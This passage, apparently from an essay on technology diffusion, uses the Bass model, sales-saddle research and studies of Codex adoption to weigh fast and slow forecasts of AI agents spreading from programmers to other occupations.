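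Nichols and Twidale admit that several of these explanations would be hard to prove, and they knew of only one study that compared an open-source program's ease of use with a commercial rival's. Commercial software had similar problems when programmers were its main customers. Companies had a stronger reason to fix them because they needed to sell to people who weren't programmers, and they could hire design specialists to help.

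The company that serves the experts may not make this change. Gabriel quotes an *Economist* report on research by Tellis and Golder, who studied 50 markets and found that the pioneer still led in only 11 per cent of them. The successful "early leaders" had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. MITS sold the first popular microcomputer to hobbyists, but Apple and IBM put more money into making one that people other than hobbyists wanted.

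Experts sometimes simplify a product themselves, especially when the difficult part annoys them too. Early versions of Linux were hard to install even for skilled users. Debian's volunteers set out to make installation easier, and other projects and companies followed. They turned a long series of manual steps into an automatic process that beginners could run and programmers could still change.

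## What expert adoption can and cannot forecast

In the 1990s, someone who predicted mass adoption from programmers' enthusiasm would have been right about the web but wrong about Linux, which most desktops didn't run even after it became easier to install. To forecast from expert enthusiasm, a person needs to know how often the public follows experts, how many people eventually do, and how long they take.

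### Counting the failures

Selection bias can make expert enthusiasm look like a better predictor of success than it is. Suppose experts loved 50 technologies and 10 of them spread to the public (these numbers are invented). Only 20 per cent succeeded, but a historian who writes only about those 10 will find enthusiastic experts at the start of every story, and readers may conclude that expert enthusiasm reliably predicts success.

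A 20 per cent chance could still be worth knowing about. It depends on what happened to the technologies that experts ignored:

| | Spread | Didn't spread | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts loved it | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Experts ignored it | 19 | 931 | 2% |

In this imaginary world, expert enthusiasm makes success ten times as likely, but most of the technologies that experts love still fail. Readers can't learn either fact from the stories of the 10 successes.

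Real numbers for such a table are hard to collect because failed hobbies leave few records and people disagree about what counts as a separate technology. Adding desktop Linux, cryptocurrency and headsets to the usual list of platforms shows that experts are sometimes wrong, but it doesn't establish how often, because people remember those three partly for having disappointed someone. It is better to write the list before anyone knows the outcome, as Dixon did with his hobbies of 2013, but his list had only about half a dozen entries, too few to estimate a rate.

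### The Bass model

Even if a technology is certain to spread, its first users may say little about how far it will go. The usual tool for turning early sales into a forecast is a model that the marketing professor Frank Bass published in 1969:

*f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*)) = *p* + *qF*(*t*)

*F*(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the rate at which that share is growing. Dividing *f*(*t*) by 1 − *F*(*t*), the share who haven't adopted yet, gives the rate at which the remaining people adopt.

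On the right-hand side, *p* measures how readily people adopt regardless of what others are doing, for example because they saw an advertisement. *q* measures how strongly existing adopters influence everyone else, so its effect grows with *F*(*t*). In Iowa, the seed salesmen would contribute to *p* and the neighbours to *q*.

With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, people who haven't yet adopted the product do so at a rate of 3 per cent a year when it goes on sale. Once half of the eventual adopters have it, the rate rises to 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22, or 22 per cent a year.

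A forecast also needs *m*, the total number of people who will ever adopt. Solving the equation gives the share of them who have adopted by any date:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) *e*^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Consider two invented markets. The smaller has 25 million eventual users, with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. The larger has 100 million, with the same *q*, but its members are only a quarter as likely to adopt unprompted, so *p* = 0.0075. After three years in the smaller market, *e*^(−0.41 × 3) is about 0.292. *F*(3) is then 0.708 divided by 4.70, or about 15 per cent, which is 3.8 million people. The same calculation for other years gives these totals:

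| Years on sale | Users in the smaller market | Users in the larger market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 2 | 2.1 million | 2.2 million |
| 3 | 3.8 million | 4.1 million |
| 5 | 8.3 million | 10.3 million |
| 10 | 20 million | 48 million |
| 15 | 24 million | 87 million |

Early sales are similar in both markets because they depend mostly on *p* multiplied by *m*, which is 750,000 people a year in each. A small group of keen people produces the same early sales as a group four times as large whose members are a quarter as keen. The difference becomes obvious only when the smaller market begins to run out of new buyers.

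A coding agent could be in either position. Its first four million users might be 15 per cent of a market made up of programmers, or 4 per cent of a market that includes most office workers. The programmers would be equally enthusiastic in both cases, so a forecaster would have to study office workers, rather than more programmers, to tell the two cases apart.

The model also treats *p*, *q* and *m* as fixed. Companies release better coding agents every few months, and each improvement could attract people who would never have wanted the earlier version.

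### Estimates from early data

In practice, analysts estimate the three numbers by choosing the values that best fit the sales so far. *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examines the errors this method produces. The estimated size of the market is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. The estimate of *q* tends to fall as analysts add later years of data, and it also falls as the estimated market gets bigger. An early forecast is therefore likely to underestimate the size of the market and overestimate how strongly its members influence one another and how quickly it fills.

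Much of the problem arises because real sales fluctuate. In the third year of the invented example, the smaller market gains about 1.6 million users and the larger one about 1.9 million. A price cut or a recession could easily hide that difference.

This bias leads forecasters to underestimate how far a successful product will spread, while selection bias leads them to overestimate a new product's chance of success. But analysts can't correct the first bias by raising every early estimate. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on whether adoption rises quickly and tails off slowly or the reverse.

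Estimates are especially poor before yearly sales have peaked. In the example, the peak comes after about six years in the smaller market and ten in the larger one. Programmers have had coding agents like Claude Code for less than two years.

### When sales dip between markets

Bass's equation produces a smooth curve because it treats all buyers as one population. If Moore is right that a chasm separates enthusiasts from practical buyers, sales might instead rise, fall and rise again. Marketing researchers use the term "saddle" for a deep drop in sales followed by a recovery.

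In *Riding the Saddle*, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) analysed real products and ran a computer simulation of individual buyers in an early market and a main market. When buyers in the two markets communicated little with each other, more than half of the simulated products went through a saddle. When buyers communicated almost as much across the two markets as within them, fewer than 5 per cent did.

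Those percentages depend on how the researchers set up the simulation, but real products often show the same pattern. In *Blazing Saddles*, Goldenberg and colleagues tested a similar model on seven kinds of product. All but mobile phones had a clear saddle lasting at least a year. Poor communication between two markets could explain the drop for PCs, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. For CD players and answering machines, the model produced a delay in adoption but no drop.

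Sales can also dip for reasons unrelated to a gap between experts and the public. *Getting a grip on the saddle* (2011) covered ten products in 19 countries and found that temporary dips in sales, called saddles, were fairly common. It also tested business cycles and changes in technology as possible explanations. If sales of coding agents fell during a recession, that would be weak evidence that other workers had rejected the agents.

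The simulation suggests tracking how often developers work alongside people in other jobs. At Microsoft, engineers were much more likely to try an agent if their close colleagues used one. Those colleagues were mostly engineers too, but a lawyer who shares an office with developers might learn from them in the same way. A lawyer at a small firm may not know anyone who has used an agent.

### Two reasons developers might lead

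Developers may be ahead simply because they try new technology early. *Programming in 2026*, an essay by a programmer, takes this view. It says programmers "dive right in", while large companies take years or decades to adopt new technology, and lawyers, doctors and accountants are also slower. If that is the reason, other occupations should follow with existing tools once people try them.

Developers may instead be ahead because a computer can check code automatically, which makes AI easier to train and safer to use for programming, as Karpathy argued. In that case, today's agents would still disappoint an accountant five years from now, and other occupations will follow only as the tools improve at their work.

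The two explanations predict different things:

| Evidence to collect | If developers adopt everything early | If AI mainly suits work a computer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' use of AI for tasks other than code | Well ahead of other people's | About the same as other people's |
| People in other jobs who try an agent today | Most keep using it | Many give it up |
| Growth in other jobs | Gradual, some years behind developers | Sudden, when a tool gets better at that job |
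| Jobs with results that are easy to check, such as bookkeeping | No faster than other office jobs | Soon after developers |

The survey by Bick and colleagues somewhat supports the first explanation, because AI use depended more on the individual worker than on the task. But the survey counted any use of AI, including the occasional question to a chatbot.

For agents, the second explanation has more support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. A narrower gap would suggest that other occupations will soon get tools as useful as the ones programmers have.

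An experiment could better separate the explanations. Researchers could give the same agent and the same training to randomly chosen lawyers, accountants and developers, and record who still uses the agent six months later and how much work they finish. They could then give half of each group a better agent. If the lawyers' use rose only in the half with the better agent, the original agent's quality had been limiting their use. If it rose equally in both halves, they had mostly needed time.

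### Codex among OpenAI's own staff

Some companies already give every employee the same agent. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of people who used ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's agent: those with personal accounts, those with accounts from their organisations, and OpenAI's own employees. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers didn't have to read them. These are some of the results up to 11 June 2026:

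| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all text produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once in the past week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions, called skills, in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

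The study's first main finding is that agents are spreading quickly but unevenly. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, and grew fastest among non-developers. OpenAI also released Mac and Windows apps and improved Codex for general office work, so easier access may explain part of that growth.

Second, people mostly use Codex to get work done, whereas many ask ChatGPT for information or advice. They are also giving Codex longer jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of people with personal accounts asked for at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 25.6 per cent did. A classifier estimated these times from the requests, so the shares reflect what people asked for, not what Codex successfully finished.

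Third, most requests still relate to software, but they are more varied where people use Codex most. OpenAI's employees also use it for research, planning, recruiting, sales and other work.

The heaviest users manage several agents and reuse instructions instead of asking for one thing at a time. More than a quarter of OpenAI's Codex users had at least five agents running at once at some point during the week. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the top 1 per cent averaged at least 71 hours of agent work in a day, which is possible only with several agents in parallel.

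The order in which OpenAI's departments switched to Codex is the most useful evidence for a forecaster. In January 2026, engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex (measured by the amount of text produced), while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Those two departments reached about 20 per cent by early April and about 75 per cent within another month. By June the figure was above 90 per cent in almost every department. The lawyers were only a few months behind the engineers, and they switched faster once they started.

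Outside OpenAI, Codex produced 26.8 per cent of the average engineer's AI text and 1.9 per cent of the average legal worker's. These averages give everyone equal weight, including people who never open Codex. Codex's share of each group's total text is higher, at 88.3 per cent for engineers and 17.6 per cent for legal workers, because the people who use Codex produce so much more text. If nine lawyers each generate 100 words with ChatGPT and a tenth generates 10,000 with Codex, the average lawyer's Codex share is 10 per cent, but Codex accounts for 92 per cent of the words.

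Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI an unusually favourable setting for agents. Its employees know the newest models well and can use them without limits. Managers encourage their use, colleagues share advice, and much of the work is close to the systems the company is building. The jump in April also coincided with a company-wide effort that included training sessions. An ordinary law firm has few of these advantages.

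The comparison is still informative, because people outside OpenAI could use Codex too and mostly didn't. Johnston and colleagues argue that the three groups would use it in similar ways if only the tool's quality mattered. Differences in access to files, managers' expectations, skills and procedures for checking the work probably account for much of the gap. But the groups also do different work, and someone who joins an AI company's legal department may be keener on AI than most lawyers.

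The result does not clearly favor either explanation of developers' lead. Lawyers caught up within months, as would be expected if developers merely adopt early. But the tool was also improving at office work during those months, and the company was encouraging everyone to use it.

The amount of text also doesn't show how much useful work people did. The median legal employee at OpenAI produced 13 times as much AI text in June as in November, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. Agents write a lot while working through a task, so switching from a chatbot to an agent would raise these figures even if the person finished the same work. Everyone who conducted the study was an employee or paid contractor of OpenAI, which sells the product they studied.

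### The fast view

Many people in the industry expect other occupations to follow developers soon. *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), an essay by Matt Shumer that went viral in February, makes this case. Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, compares the present to February 2020, when only a few people were worried about Covid. He writes that he no longer does the technical work of his job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours, and returns to find that the AI has written it, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found.

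Shumer presents this as a report of what has already happened to technology workers and a warning that other people are next. He names law, finance, medicine, accounting and several other fields, and cites AI developers who expect the change within one to five years. One of them, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time. Shumer thinks this wave is different because AI improves at all mental work at once. He says a displaced factory worker could retrain for office work, but AI will also be getting better at whatever job a displaced office worker tries next.

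Shumer argues that people who tried AI and found it disappointing used an old or free version. He also cites an example from outside software, the managing partner of a large law firm, who spends hours a day using AI and finds it noticeably better every couple of months.

His account of his own work is believable, and many other programmers noticed a similar change around the same time. His inference from programmers to everyone else is weaker, because it depends on AI improving about as fast at other work as at code, and the evidence on open-ended tasks casts doubt on that. The comparison with Covid is also misleading, because people caught the virus without deciding to, whereas a hospital or a bank has to decide to use an agent and then change its own practices.

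Shumer partly accepts this. He lists things that will slow AI down, including trust built over years, physical work, jobs where a licensed person must take legal responsibility, and heavy regulation. He thinks they will only delay it. But if the delay is 20 years in medicine and two in advertising, its length matters more to a forecast than the date when AI becomes capable of the work.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing …*, agree with Shumer that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but call his other conclusions irresponsible. Some AI researchers also doubt that most people have felt much change. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, wrote in September that he could easily have gone without thinking about AI during a few weeks off for his wedding. He considers AI "a rounding error in everyday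 life" so far, and thinks the revolution it has started could take a century.

### The slow view

The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Individuals then decide whether to adopt the product and learn to use it well. Finally, organisations and laws have to adapt, which is often the slowest stage because many people must agree. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems caused by the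 delay are obvious.

On this view, faster progress in the laboratory speeds up only the early stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by the same pair, warns against confusing how many people can use a product with how much they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. But obstacles to use can disappear quickly. Use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, with a feature that selected them automatically.

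A standard example of a long delay among economic historians is the switch from steam to electric power in factories, which Johnston and colleagues retell from a 1990 article by Paul David. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The bigger gains came when they used many small motors, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work. This took decades, partly because redesigning a factory was expensive. A company that uses agents to write code faster but keeps its old procedures for planning and review is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept its old layout.

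### How each side answers the other

Software developers are the hardest case for the view that AI will spread slowly, because they adopted agents so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) address this case in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* by dividing a developer's job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They argue that AI has already shortened the writing, but that the other two parts will keep people busy however good the models get.

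Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30 per cent. They also cite Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In New York State, companies that announce mass layoffs have to say whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, but many have willingly mentioned AI to their investors.

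The best answer to Shumer from those who expect a slow shift is that developers have the most capable tools, face few regulations and have been enthusiastic for years, yet companies still employ them. If his experience shows what will happen in other jobs, it should at least describe most jobs in his own field.

The answer is less convincing about the future. A 30 per cent rise in releases is large for a technology this new, and review may not need people as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated tools came to review more changes than people did, without a visible fall in quality. Narayanan and Kapoor are also only partly right that earlier hopes of opening programming to everyone, including those for FORTRAN, never came true. FORTRAN didn't turn the public into programmers, but at General Motors it let many engineers and scientists write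 their own programs.

People who expect fast change can reasonably argue that agents are easier to experiment with than electric motors were. A factory owner had to buy new equipment and perhaps a new building, whereas a team that uses agents can try a new way of working and drop it within a week. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such cheap experiments could let new methods spread faster than in earlier shifts. OpenAI's legal department is a striking example, though OpenAI didn't have to persuade regulators, clients or sceptical managers. For a hospital, persuading such groups may be harder than reorganizing the work.

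The two sides are also partly forecasting different things. A company's employees can all start using agents within months, while its output, staffing and prices take years to change. So far, the evidence favours the fast view on how quickly people can adopt agents in a supportive workplace, and the slow view on how quickly this affects finished work.

The view that AI spreads slowly has changed somewhat since 2025. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling of rapid change as an illusion. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while PCs became cheaper, but a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide whether to use it. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster.

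A larger revision concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The original essay hardly discussed it, because Narayanan and Kapoor believed that the speed of people and institutions would still limit even a much better AI. In the guide they conceded that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is such a break with the past, though he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace. The history of earlier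 platforms is of limited help in judging whether they are right, because people did nearly all the work of improving compilers, PCs and phones.
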